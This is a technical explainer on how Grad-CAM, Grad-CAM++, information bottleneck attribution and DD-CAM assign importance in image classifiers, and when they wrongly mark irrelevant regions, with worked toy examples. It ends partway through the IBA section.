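# Grad-CAM, information bottleneck attribution and extremal perturbation: how they explain image classifiers, and how well they keep importance off irrelevant regions

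## Heatmaps for image classifiers, and what counts as an irrelevant region

Grad-CAM, information bottleneck attribution (IBA) and extremal perturbation are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list ("tiger cat", "airliner" and so on). Each method produces a heatmap, an array with one score per image location, meant to show how much that location mattered to the output. Software usually displays the heatmap as a coloured layer over the picture. Grad-CAM computes the scores from the network's internal activations and their gradients, IBA from the effect of replacing internal features with noise, and extremal perturbation from a search for the region of a given size that most affects the output.

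Procedures of this kind are called attribution methods. There are many, and Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) remarked in *Do Explanations Explain?* that methods built for the same problem mark different parts of the same image. They tested nine methods on images containing a patch generated to have no influence on the output. Grad-CAM, information bottleneck attribution and extremal perturbation did best at keeping importance off that patch. How much this result shows depends on what "no influence" means, and people use that phrase for at least four different things.

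### From pixels to class scores

Most experiments with these methods use convolutional neural networks, and the field's vocabulary comes from them, although *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes a newer design, the vision transformer, as the state of the art for many vision tasks. The basic unit is the neuron, which Fel defines as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. That non-linear function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

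A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of perhaps 3 × 3 weights, across the picture and computes one value at each position. The resulting grid is a feature map, with high values where the picture matches the filter. A layer has many filters, or channels, so it produces a stack of maps, to which the next layer applies its own filters. Early filters respond to local patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations such as the parts of an object. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps. VGG-16, a network used in many of the experiments, takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 × 14.

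Each value in a feature map depends on a limited window of the picture, its receptive field. After one layer of 3 × 3 filters the window is 3 × 3 pixels, after two layers it is 5 × 5, and pooling widens it faster. Khakzar (2023) points out in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* that regions outside the window have no effect on the value, which is why one can read locations off feature maps. But a region inside the window may or may not have contributed, and in late layers the windows are large. When software stretches the 14 × 14 grid over the picture, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, but its value can depend on pixels well outside that block.

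At the end, the network turns its stack of maps into one score per class. The simplest way is to average each map over all its positions, which is called global average pooling, and use a weighted sum of the averages as the class score. A 2 × 2 map with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 averages to 1, and if its weight for the class "dog" is 3, it adds 3 to the dog score. It would add the same 3 if the 4 were in another corner. Other networks, such as VGG-16, use fully connected layers instead, in which every neuron receives every value from the previous layer.

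The raw class score is called the logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Whether a region is relevant can depend on whether one explains the logit or the probability. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a picture a dog logit of 2 and a cat logit of 0, so that the dog probability is e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88. If adding a cat in the corner raises the cat logit to 2 and leaves the dog logit unchanged, the dog probability drops to 0.5. The cat is therefore irrelevant to the dog logit but quite relevant to the dog probability. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the score before the softmax.

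The gradient of a score gives, for each pixel or each value in a feature map, the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. Because it describes only small changes, a pattern can have zero gradient and still be relevant. For example, suppose a score rises with the strength x of some pattern and levels off at 1, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 3 the slope is zero, but removing the pattern would lower the score from 1 to 0.

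### What a heatmap is a claim about

Fel defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns one number per input variable, where a higher number means greater importance. For a classifier, one must also choose which class's score to explain. A heatmap is therefore a claim about which places in a particular picture led a particular network to its score for that class. Those places may differ from where an object of that class appears, although with a good network the two will often coincide. A heatmap also doesn't show which property of a place mattered, since colour, outline and texture all occupy the same cells.

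Researchers use the word "spurious" for two different faults. A spurious cue is a pattern that helped the model on its training images but has no real connection with the class. For example, Khakzar raises the possibility that a pneumonia classifier could exploit traces of the scanning device in chest X-rays. If the network does use such traces, a heatmap that marks them is correct and useful. Spurious importance is a high score on a region that did not influence the output, which makes the explanation wrong regardless of how good the model is.

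A classifier of doctors and nurses from the Grad-CAM paper shows why the distinction matters. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures per class from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source. Its accuracy was 82% on a test set that, according to the longer version of the paper, Selvaraju (2016), had the genders balanced across the two classes. The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which was consistent with the model relying on gender. The model also mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and in the search results used for training, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

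With those proportions, the rule "man means doctor, woman means nurse" is right for 85.5% of the search results, so it is unsurprising that the model learned it. On the balanced test set, the same rule would score 50%. The model reached 82%, so it must have used something besides gender, and the heatmaps may not fully explain its predictions.

The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 90%. Selvaraju shows an image of a nurse that both models classify correctly. The biased model's heatmap is on the face, while the retrained model's is on the short sleeves. In an image of a doctor that only the retrained model classifies correctly, that model's heatmap is on the white coat and the stethoscope.

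If the original network had instead relied on the stethoscope and Grad-CAM had still highlighted the face, the team would have collected pictures of male nurses to correct a bias the model did not have, and left its real weaknesses unfixed. It would be worse if the network relied on the face but the heatmap highlighted the white coat, because the network would then look fit for use. A reviewer who judges heatmaps by whether they highlight sensible objects would approve that false heatmap and reject the one that revealed the bias.

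In the actual case, the evidence for Grad-CAM's explanation comes from outside the heatmaps: the pattern of errors, the make-up of the training images and the gain after retraining. This evidence gives stronger support to the claim that gender influenced the classifier than to the claim that the highlighted pixels did. Clothes and build also carry information about gender, and the paper's figure marks correct and incorrect focus with hand-drawn boxes.

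### The definition of a null feature

To convict a heatmap of spurious importance one needs a definition of "did not influence" that does not itself rest on a heatmap. Khakzar and colleagues take theirs from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a joint payoff among players. Split the picture into n features; in their work a feature is a patch of pixels with its particular values. Write f(S) for the chosen output when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i is null for that output if

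f(S ∪ {i}) = f(S) for every set S of other features.

Feature i is null if adding it never changes the score, whatever else is in the picture. This gives one equation for each combination of the other features, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ equations for n features. Deleting i from the complete picture and finding the same score checks only one of them. For a grid of 14 × 14 locations, there are 2¹⁹⁵ equations per location, or about 5 × 10⁵⁸. That is too many to check for an ordinary photograph, so researchers who want a certified null feature have to construct one. If a picture has only two patches, each patch has two equations to check.

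If two patches are both null, the pair is null too, because removing them one after the other leaves the output unchanged at each step. The definition applies to one output at a time, since a patch can be null for one class and decisive for another, as the cat in the corner showed. It also requires the output to stay exactly the same, which seldom happens in real networks because almost any change to the pixels shifts a logit slightly. In practice, experimenters accept a small difference unless the structure of the network rules out any effect.

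### Removal needs a replacement

Computing f(S) requires choosing a reference input, which supplies the values that replace a removed patch, because a network such as VGG-16 requires a full grid of numbers. Khakzar and colleagues accept that a contribution exists only relative to a reference, and they use random noise as theirs. Other options are black pixels, blur, or the output of an inpainting model, which fills a hole to match its surroundings. Khakzar suggests that sky is the natural way to represent absence in photographs of flying birds.

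Whether a region counts as irrelevant can depend on this choice. Imagine a detector for black cats whose score is 1 − x, where x is the brightness of one central patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The picture shows a black cat, so x = 0 and the score is 1. Replacing the patch with black pixels leaves the score at 1. There are no other features, so this one check covers every set S, and the cat is null. Mid-grey pixels (x = 0.5) lower the score to 0.5, and white pixels lower it to 0, which makes the cat the whole of the evidence.

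Black is a bad reference for a black object, as Khakzar also points out. But a reference that stands out can produce the opposite error. A grey square on a lawn adds new edges, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data. If the score then drops, one cannot tell whether the cause was the loss of what the square covers or the square itself. Khakzar considers this a significant problem for every evaluation that relies on removal, and inpainting only reduces it. A claim that a region is irrelevant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

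The size of the features also matters. Khakzar notes that occluding single pixels and occluding patches give markedly different heatmaps for the same image. This is expected where neighbouring pixels carry the same information, because removing one barely affects the prediction but removing them all overturns it.

### Three models with two patches

People mean different things by "irrelevant", and models small enough to work out by hand can show most of the differences. In these examples, a picture has two patches, A and B, each present (1) or absent (0), and the picture to explain contains both. The table gives the output of three models for all four combinations.

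| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f = max(A, B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f = A − B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In f = A, the output does not depend on B. In f = max(A, B), the evidence is redundant because either patch is enough. Khakzar gives the example of a network that can recognise a Persian cat with full confidence from either the ears or the whiskers. In f = A − B, patch B is evidence against the class.

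For B to be null, "B only" must equal "Neither" and "Both" must equal "A only". The model f = A meets both conditions. The model f = max(A, B) meets the second condition but not the first, because B alone raises the score from 0 to 1, so B is not null. The model f = A − B meets neither condition.

Three common rules can be used to score B. Single removal deletes B from the full picture and measures the drop in score, f(both) − f(A only). The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, averages what B adds over all the orders in which the patches could be added. With two patches, that is the average of f(B only) − f(neither) and f(both) − f(A only). The smallest-sufficient-region rule keeps the fewest patches that score at least as high as the full picture.

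| Model | Single removal of B | Shapley value of B | Smallest sufficient region | Status of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = A | 0 | 0 | A | null |
| f = max(A, B) | 0 | ½ | A or B, a tie | redundant |
| f = A − B | −1 | −1 | empty | negative |

Removing one patch at a time cannot distinguish a null patch from a redundant one. For f = max(A, B), it assigns zero to both A and B, so the whole heatmap is blank even though the score is 1 and would fall to 0 if both patches were removed. Occlusion works this way, masking each patch in turn and recording the change in score. Selvaraju and colleagues chose occlusion as the standard of faithfulness for their own heatmaps, and by that standard a method that assigns importance to redundant patches can look unfaithful.

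The smallest-region rule has a different weakness. For f = A − B, the full picture and an empty picture both score 0, so the rule keeps nothing, not even A. A variant that selects the best single patch would keep A, with a score of 1. Both versions leave out B, as they also do for f = A, so null and negative patches look the same. When patches are redundant, the rule keeps one and gives the others no importance, even though any one of them would have been enough for the network.

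The Shapley value separates the three cases. It is the only assignment that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the difference between the full and the empty picture (efficiency), interchangeable features score the same (symmetry), null features score zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores (linearity). Efficiency and symmetry together give the cat's ears and whiskers half each. Khakzar writes that the null-feature condition forbids a zero for either, but that condition only sets the scores of null features.

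A feature with a Shapley value of zero is not necessarily a null feature either. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two patches, A and B, is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding B raises the output by 1 if A is absent and lowers it by 1 if A is present, so B's Shapley value is zero even though B affects the output. Khakzar also cautions that the exact calculation needs 2ⁿ outputs for n features, that the approximations people use instead can break the four conditions, and that the choice of reference is still open.

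Necessity and sufficiency account for much of the disagreement among the rules. A patch is necessary if the score is lost when the patch is removed, and sufficient if it can produce the score alone. In f = A, patch A is both. In f = max(A, B), each patch is sufficient but not necessary. In a fourth model, f = min(A, B), each patch is necessary but not sufficient, yet the Shapley value of B is ½, as it is for max(A, B). Single removal tests for necessary patches, while the smallest-region rule tries to find a sufficient set. Two heatmaps that differ for this reason may both be correct, because they measure different properties.

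B is unnecessary in all three models in the tables, in the sense that removing it does not lower the model's score. It is null in f = A, redundant in f = max(A, B) and negative in f = A − B. High importance on B is clearly spurious only in f = A. Khakzar and colleagues think redundant patches should get equal credit, though someone who wants the smallest sufficient evidence could reasonably prefer to mark just one. Highlighting the negative patch is right if brightness means "mattered" and wrong if it means "supported the class". The second reading fits Grad-CAM, because its last step sets negative totals to zero, which leaves a region that counts against the class as blank as one that has no effect.

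### Why outlines drawn by people do not settle it

Many evaluations compare heatmaps with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects in a picture. Suppose an annotator outlines A as the object and leaves B as background. The outline is the same for all three models because it depends only on the picture, but whether B is null, redundant, negative or merely unnecessary also depends on the network. Even a careful outline therefore cannot show which of these B is.

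Khakzar argues that a network can classify ImageNet pictures from patterns that do not resemble anything people would use. This challenges the usual defence of object outlines, which is that a good classifier must be using the object. If so, an evaluator who trusts the outlines risks approving a method that marks the object regardless of what the classifier used, and rejecting one that correctly marks the background. Outlines of two objects in one picture will still show whether a method marks the same places whichever class one asks about.

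Generated images give the experimenter more control over which features predict the label, but not over which of those features the network uses. For example, one can train a network on images of simple shapes in which only a red rectangle predicts the label. The network might rely on the rectangle's edges, the strip of colour next to them, or the whole surface. If it uses only the edges, the interior is null, and a heatmap that fills the rectangle evenly is wrong even though every marked pixel lies inside the right object.

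## Grad-CAM: weighting feature maps by their gradients

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works only on networks that end in a particular way, but on those its scores are exact in a sense that Grad-CAM's often are not. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) to find objects in pictures without training on outlines.

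### Class activation mapping

CAM needs a network whose last convolutional layer feeds straight into global average pooling, followed by one linear layer that turns the averages into class scores. Write Aᵏᵢⱼ for the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z for the number of positions in a map, and wₖ for the weight that connects map k to the class. Leaving out the constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the logit is

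y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ.

Everything here is a sum, so one can add up over the maps first and over the positions afterwards:

y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ.

M is the heatmap. The 2 × 2 map from the previous section has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and a weight of 3 for "dog". If we add a second map with the values 0, 2, 0, 0 and a weight of −2, the heatmap is 12, −4, 0, 0. Its average is 2, which is the dog logit.

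Setting every channel to zero at a single position lowers the logit by Mᵢⱼ/Z, whatever the other positions contain. So with zero as the reference input, a position in the last layer is null exactly when its CAM score is zero, and its Shapley value is Mᵢⱼ/Z. This guarantee applies only to positions in the last feature maps, not to the pixels underneath them.

Many networks of the time ended in fully connected layers, which Zhou and colleagues had to replace with a new convolutional layer, the pooling and a linear layer before training the networks further. The share of ImageNet pictures for which VGG's top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older and smaller network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. The heatmaps therefore explained a modified and somewhat less accurate classifier, so they were little help for understanding the original.

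### From class weights to gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need to rebuild by computing a substitute for wₖ from the gradient. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Run the picture through the network and store the feature maps Aᵏ of one convolutional layer, normally the last.
2. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to every value in those maps, ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Average the gradient over all positions of each map, which gives one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
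4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps up: Σₖ αₖAᵏ.
5. Apply the ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero.
6. Stretch the small grid to the size of the picture. Software usually also divides by the largest value, so that the brightest point is 1.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and works for any output that is a differentiable function of the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues also used it on a network that answers questions about pictures. They asked the network for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The heatmap for the "red" score highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, and the heatmap for the "yellow" score highlighted the cap.

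When only pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, Grad-CAM gives the same rescaled map as CAM, except that it sets negative cells to zero. The gradient of the logit is then wₖ/Z at every position of map k, so its average is also wₖ/Z, and step 4 gives M/Z. Rescaling removes the factor 1/Z. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, ends in this way, so CAM's guarantee also holds for Grad-CAM at its last convolutional layer, for the cells with positive totals.

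### One weight for a whole map

Other networks lose the guarantee at step 3. For example, a layer might have one channel and two locations, with the pattern present at both, so that A = (1, 1). If the next layer is dense (fully connected) with weights (2, 0), the logit is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. The gradient is (2, 0) and its average is 1, so Grad-CAM returns 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). This puts half of the importance on the second location, which has no effect on the logit.

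If average pooling with a weight of 2 replaces the dense layer, the logit is again 2. The gradient is now (1, 1), its average is again 1, and Grad-CAM returns the same heatmap, (1, 1). The heatmap is correct this time because each location supplies half of the score, whereas the second location is null in the network with the dense layer.

The table shows three more cases. Its last column lists the product of each activation and its own gradient, which in these linear examples is the location's exact contribution to the logit.

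| What follows the layer | Activations | Logit | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Exact contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, weight 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Dense, weights (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Dense, weights (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Dense, weights (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Dense, weights (2, −2) | (1, 1) | 0 | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

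With the weights (3, −1), Grad-CAM gives full brightness to a location that lowers the class score. In the fourth case, the pattern is present only at the ignored location, and Grad-CAM assigns all the importance there. The last case has the opposite fault, because the heatmap is blank even though both locations matter and only their weights cancel.

These results follow from what αₖ measures. It is proportional to the rate at which the logit would rise if every value in map k increased by the same amount, so it describes the channel as a whole. Step 4 then applies it wherever the channel is active in this picture, which implicitly assumes that the rest of the network treats all those places alike. The assumption holds for average pooling but can fail for a dense layer, which has a separate weight for each position.

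In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) make this their main criticism of the whole CAM family. They demonstrate the fault with a theorem and with a trained network that cannot use part of the image. Among the variants they examine, only HiResCAM, which weights each location separately, avoids it.

The same software can therefore be harmless on one network and misleading on another. On VGG-16, it can mislead even at the last convolutional layer because fully connected layers follow. ResNet-50 is safe at that layer but not at earlier ones, because the later ReLUs pass the gradient on at some positions and block it at others. A weight that differs between positions makes the heatmap wrong only if the channel is also active where its influence is small or absent.

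### Coarse grids, wide windows and missing negatives

Even when the channel weights are right, Grad-CAM can highlight irrelevant pixels because it scores the cells of a coarse grid. On a 224 × 224 image, each cell of a 14 × 14 map covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32. Anything smaller than a block shares one score with its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues blamed GoogLeNet's poor localisation on its 7 × 7 maps. Their version with 14 × 14 maps classified images less accurately but located objects better.

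Stretching the grid then spreads the scores further. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills in the pixels between two cell centres with values that change gradually from one score to the other. If one cell scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0, the pixels on the border between them get 0.5, and the colour fades to nothing only at the neighbour's centre. With 7 × 7 maps, this puts a band of colour 16 pixels wide on a block whose own score is zero. This effect alone means that an irrelevant patch beside a decisive one will nearly always receive some colour.

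Receptive fields are even wider than these blocks, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network gives an idea of how much. They disconnected the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. Those rows cover 64% of the picture, but only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, lost all influence on the output. The other 40% could still affect the score through the connected cells above. A bright cell over grass may therefore correctly show where the feature map was important but wrongly suggest that the grass was, if the filter was responding to the dog next to it.

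When Selvaraju and colleagues moved Grad-CAM to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, localisation became steadily worse, even though those layers have finer grids and smaller windows. They think this is because early filters detect local patterns that matter mainly to the next layer, while late filters detect something closer to objects. Averaging the gradient may also contribute, because an edge filter is active all over a picture and the few edges that help the class get the same weight as all the rest.

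The ReLU in step 5 cannot create spurious importance, since it only sets negative scores to zero, but this means a blank area may have had a negative score. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the ReLU by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with a box drawn by a person. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They explain that negative totals tend to lie on objects of other classes. Removing them therefore helps to find objects, but it doesn't show that the removed regions were irrelevant. In the same test, a version that took the absolute value of every gradient had a slightly lower error of 58.19%, although it discards the difference between evidence for and against a class. The researchers caution that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test hardly measures class sensitivity.

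Reversing the sign of the gradient before averaging recovers the deleted part, because every αₖ changes sign and the ReLU then keeps the cells it removed before. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" marks the dog. A reader can compare the two maps to distinguish evidence against the class from no evidence, although cells where positive and negative channels cancel are blank in both.

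Rescaling also hides how much evidence there was. A cell with a total of 0.01, if that is the largest in its grid, appears as bright as a cell with the largest total of 100 in another picture. This makes one of the original experiments hard to interpret. Selvaraju and colleagues changed a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM for "boxer" still marked the dog, which they count as robustness to adversarial noise. The probabilities are compatible with two explanations. If the boxer logit stayed high and the airliner logit rose above it, the claim of robustness is fair. If the boxer logit collapsed, the heatmap would be following the presence of a dog and not its influence on the score.

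### What Grad-CAM++ changes

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) address a different weakness of Grad-CAM, which often marks only part of an object, or only some of several objects of the same class. They attribute this to its plain average of the gradients. In their example, three feature maps, each with 80 positions, respond to different parts of the evidence. The maps are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM therefore gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The third part appears less than a seventh as bright as the first, only because it is smaller.

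Grad-CAM++ replaces the average by a weighted sum of the positive gradients, with a separate coefficient for each position. The coefficients come from second and third derivatives of the exponential of the logit. That sounds expensive, but in a network built from linear layers and ReLUs the formula reduces to something short. Write gᵢⱼ for the gradient of the logit at a position and T for the sum of the map's activations. Apart from a factor shared by all the maps, which disappears in the rescaling, the weight of a map is

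Σᵢⱼ max(gᵢⱼ, 0) / (2 + gᵢⱼT).

For the three maps in the illustration, this gives 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, so the small parts are now clearly visible.

The coefficients vary by position, but the sum still combines them into one weight for the whole map, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out. In the two-location example with the dense weights (2, 0), the formula gives the map a weight of 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3. The heatmap is (1/3, 1/3), which still gives equal importance to the location that matters and the one that doesn't. With the weights (2, −2), Grad-CAM returned a blank heatmap. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradient and again returns (1/3, 1/3), so it marks the second location as evidence for the class even though that location is evidence against it.

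Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the Grad-CAM++ weights for the last convolutional layer, but both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ can mathematically be applied to other layers, since they need only the derivatives of the score with respect to a layer's feature maps. Grad-CAM++ plausibly has an advantage in earlier layers, where a useful pattern may occupy a few positions out of thousands and the gradient changes sign from place to place. Grad-CAM's plain average dilutes or cancels the contribution of those positions, while Grad-CAM++'s weighted sum of positive gradients preserves it, so fewer relevant patterns go missing. However, the weighted sum doesn't keep importance off irrelevant places where the same filter is active, and early layers have many of those.

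### Networks altered to mislead Grad-CAM

Two groups showed in 2019 that someone with access to a network can change its Grad-CAM heatmaps while barely changing its predictions. One group, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), modified the weights and structure of a VGG-16 in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*. One altered version gave a uniform heatmap for every picture, and another gave a smiley face. A third gave a different, arbitrary heatmap for each picture. A fourth gave normal heatmaps unless the picture contained a particular sticker, which the heatmap then highlighted. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation pictures was about 71.6% before and after the changes.

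The networks that yield the uniform map and the smiley face should give the same scores as the original network for every possible picture, apart from rounding errors. Whether a region is null depends only on the scores, so the same regions are null in all three networks. Grad-CAM produces a different heatmap for each network, so the three heatmaps cannot all be right. Viering and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM violates implementation invariance, an axiom that requires equal explanations for networks that always give equal outputs.

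In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained existing networks further with an added reward for misleading heatmaps, without changing their architecture. The networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, lost around 2 percentage points of top-1 accuracy. Training them to move Grad-CAM's importance to the edge of the image succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images, by a threshold the researchers chose themselves. Swapping the heatmaps of two classes, elephant and fire engine, was harder. It worked on most test images for ResNet50 and on almost none for DenseNet121.

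Further training changes the network's function, so the altered networks may have begun to rely on other regions. Heo and colleagues checked this on one altered DenseNet121 by disturbing parts of the images in order of importance. When the order came from the original network's heatmaps, the altered network's predictions suffered about as much as the original network's. When it came from the altered network's own heatmaps, its predictions suffered less than with a random order. This suggests that the altered network still relied on the same regions even though its heatmaps had changed, but the check covers only one network and has the usual problems of removing pixels.

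These results don't show that ordinary training produces such networks. Viering and colleagues write that Grad-CAM is not "broken" for normally trained models, and anyone who inspected the network's structure would see their alterations. They add that accidental failures are hard to rule out while the conditions Grad-CAM depends on are unknown. The results matter most when a network's supplier has a reason to hide something. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a network to hide a bias from a regulator instead of removing it. The doctor-and-nurse classifier could have passed an inspection this way.

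### Vision transformers and DD-CAM

All of this concerns convolutional networks, but much recent work applies the same methods to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every block of the network, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. Many designs add a class token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information from the other tokens. Only the class token is passed to the final linear layer.

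To get a Grad-CAM heatmap from such a network, researchers discard the class token, arrange the patch tokens in their original grid, and treat each entry in a token's list as a channel. A 224 × 224 pixel picture with 16 × 16 patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as in VGG-16. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six places in each block where the values can be taken, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and several later stages. Of the 175 papers it reviews that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, most don't fully specify the version used. Some choices can leave the heatmap blank. If only the class token feeds the final layer, using the patch tokens that leave the last block gives a heatmap of zeros, because those tokens don't affect the logit and their gradient is zero.

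The mixing of information between patches matters more for the question of irrelevant regions than the missing details do. A cell of a feature map depends only on its receptive field, but after one round of self-attention over the whole picture, a token can depend on any patch, regardless of its own place in the grid. Wall and colleagues note that deeper layers often lose the strict spatial structure of convolutional maps, and that arranging the tokens in a grid doesn't mean the network represents space that way.

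Other recent work is more confident. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) observes that CAM applies unchanged to transformers that have no class token and average their patch tokens before the linear layer, on the view that the tokens still correspond to regions of the picture. CAM certainly does apply unchanged, since its sum over positions is as exact for tokens as for cells. But it divides up the contribution of the final tokens, and a token over an irrelevant patch may contribute because it has taken in information from a relevant one. Attention weights can be displayed instead, but *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) cites earlier findings of artefacts in them, which extra "register" tokens can remove.

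Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, see the field moving from methods that use a single coarse layer to ones that combine layers or work on tokens. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (February 2026), in *DD-CAM*, argue that existing methods produce cluttered heatmaps because they add up contributions from every unit (a feature map in a convolutional network or a patch token in a transformer). DD-CAM instead looks for a small set of units that preserves the predicted class when all the others are set to zero.

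The search uses delta debugging, a technique programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. Suppose there are eight units and the prediction depends on units 2 and 4. The algorithm removes units 5 to 8 together and discards them because the prediction stays the same. Removing 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, changes the prediction, so the algorithm tries smaller groups. It drops unit 1, then unit 3, and stops when neither of the remaining two can be removed. The result is a set from which no single unit can be removed, though it may not be the smallest possible set. Each remaining unit is weighted by how far the logit drops without it, and the heatmap is the weighted sum.

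Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other methods on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and eight networks. Among other things, they measured how much confidence the network loses on average when it receives only the highlighted part of the picture, with 0 meaning no loss. For convolutional networks that end in pooling and a linear layer, DD-CAM scored 0.14 and Grad-CAM 0.15. For the two vision transformers, DD-CAM scored 0.08 and Grad-CAM 0.79, so the regions marked by the version of Grad-CAM they used there were far from sufficient to preserve the network's confidence. DD-CAM is slower. On the first group of networks, it needed about 1.5 seconds per picture, compared with 0.02 for Grad-CAM.

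On 1,000 chest X-rays, the regions DD-CAM highlighted overlapped with radiologists' boxes better than any competing method's regions did. On average, though, only 31% of the area it highlighted lay inside the boxes, compared with 9% for Grad-CAM. None of these tests used regions known to have no influence, so we can't tell from them how much of the other 69% was spurious.

The design itself gives reason for doubt, because in a convolutional network DD-CAM removes whole channels, not locations, and gives each channel it keeps a single weight in the heatmap. In the two-location example with dense weights (2, 0), if the prediction fails without the only channel, DD-CAM must keep that channel, and the heatmap before rescaling is again (1, 1). Removing unneeded channels can reduce clutter, but it cannot correct a needed channel that is also active in the wrong place.

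With transformers the units are locations, which is closer to what is needed. But a discarded token may still be relevant. It may be redundant with other tokens, or it may have raised the logit without being needed to keep the class in first place. DD-CAM also zeroes patch tokens only at the input to the last block, and it always keeps the class token, which has already gathered information from all the patches in earlier blocks. A patch can therefore influence the prediction through the class token and still be missing from the minimal set.

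## Information bottleneck attribution: replacing features with noise

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so a location can be bright in the heatmap even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) replaces values in the maps with noise, and sets the amount separately for each value. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) keep the network's weights fixed and replace as much of an intermediate layer as they can with random noise while the network still predicts the class. The heatmap shows how many bits of the original signal had to stay at each location.

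In the two-location example, the activations (1, 1) feed into a dense layer with the weights (2, 0). Noise at the second location has no effect on the logit, so IBA can replace that location entirely with noise and score it zero, whereas Grad-CAM gave it half of the importance. In practice, IBA comes close to this result but doesn't always reach it, because of details of the optimisation.

### Mixing the signal with noise

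Write R for one unit of the layer, meaning the value of one channel at one position. IBA replaces it with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

Each unit has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the unit passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. Schulz and colleagues estimate the noise's mean μ and variance σ² for each unit from its activations on other pictures. The noise, which is IBA's reference input, therefore has the magnitude that later layers normally receive but contains no information about the picture being explained.

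The match is imperfect. For a fixed λ, the variance of the mixture is λ² + (1 − λ)² times the normal variance, or only half of it at λ = 0.5. Schulz and colleagues point out that λ also depends on the picture, which shifts the mean and variance further. The noise is also independent from unit to unit, while neighbouring activations in a photograph resemble each other. The method therefore still makes unnatural replacements, but in the features instead of the pixels.

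### The objective and its upper bound

The objective comes from the information bottleneck principle, which asks for a Z that shares as much information as possible with the label Y and as little as possible with the input:

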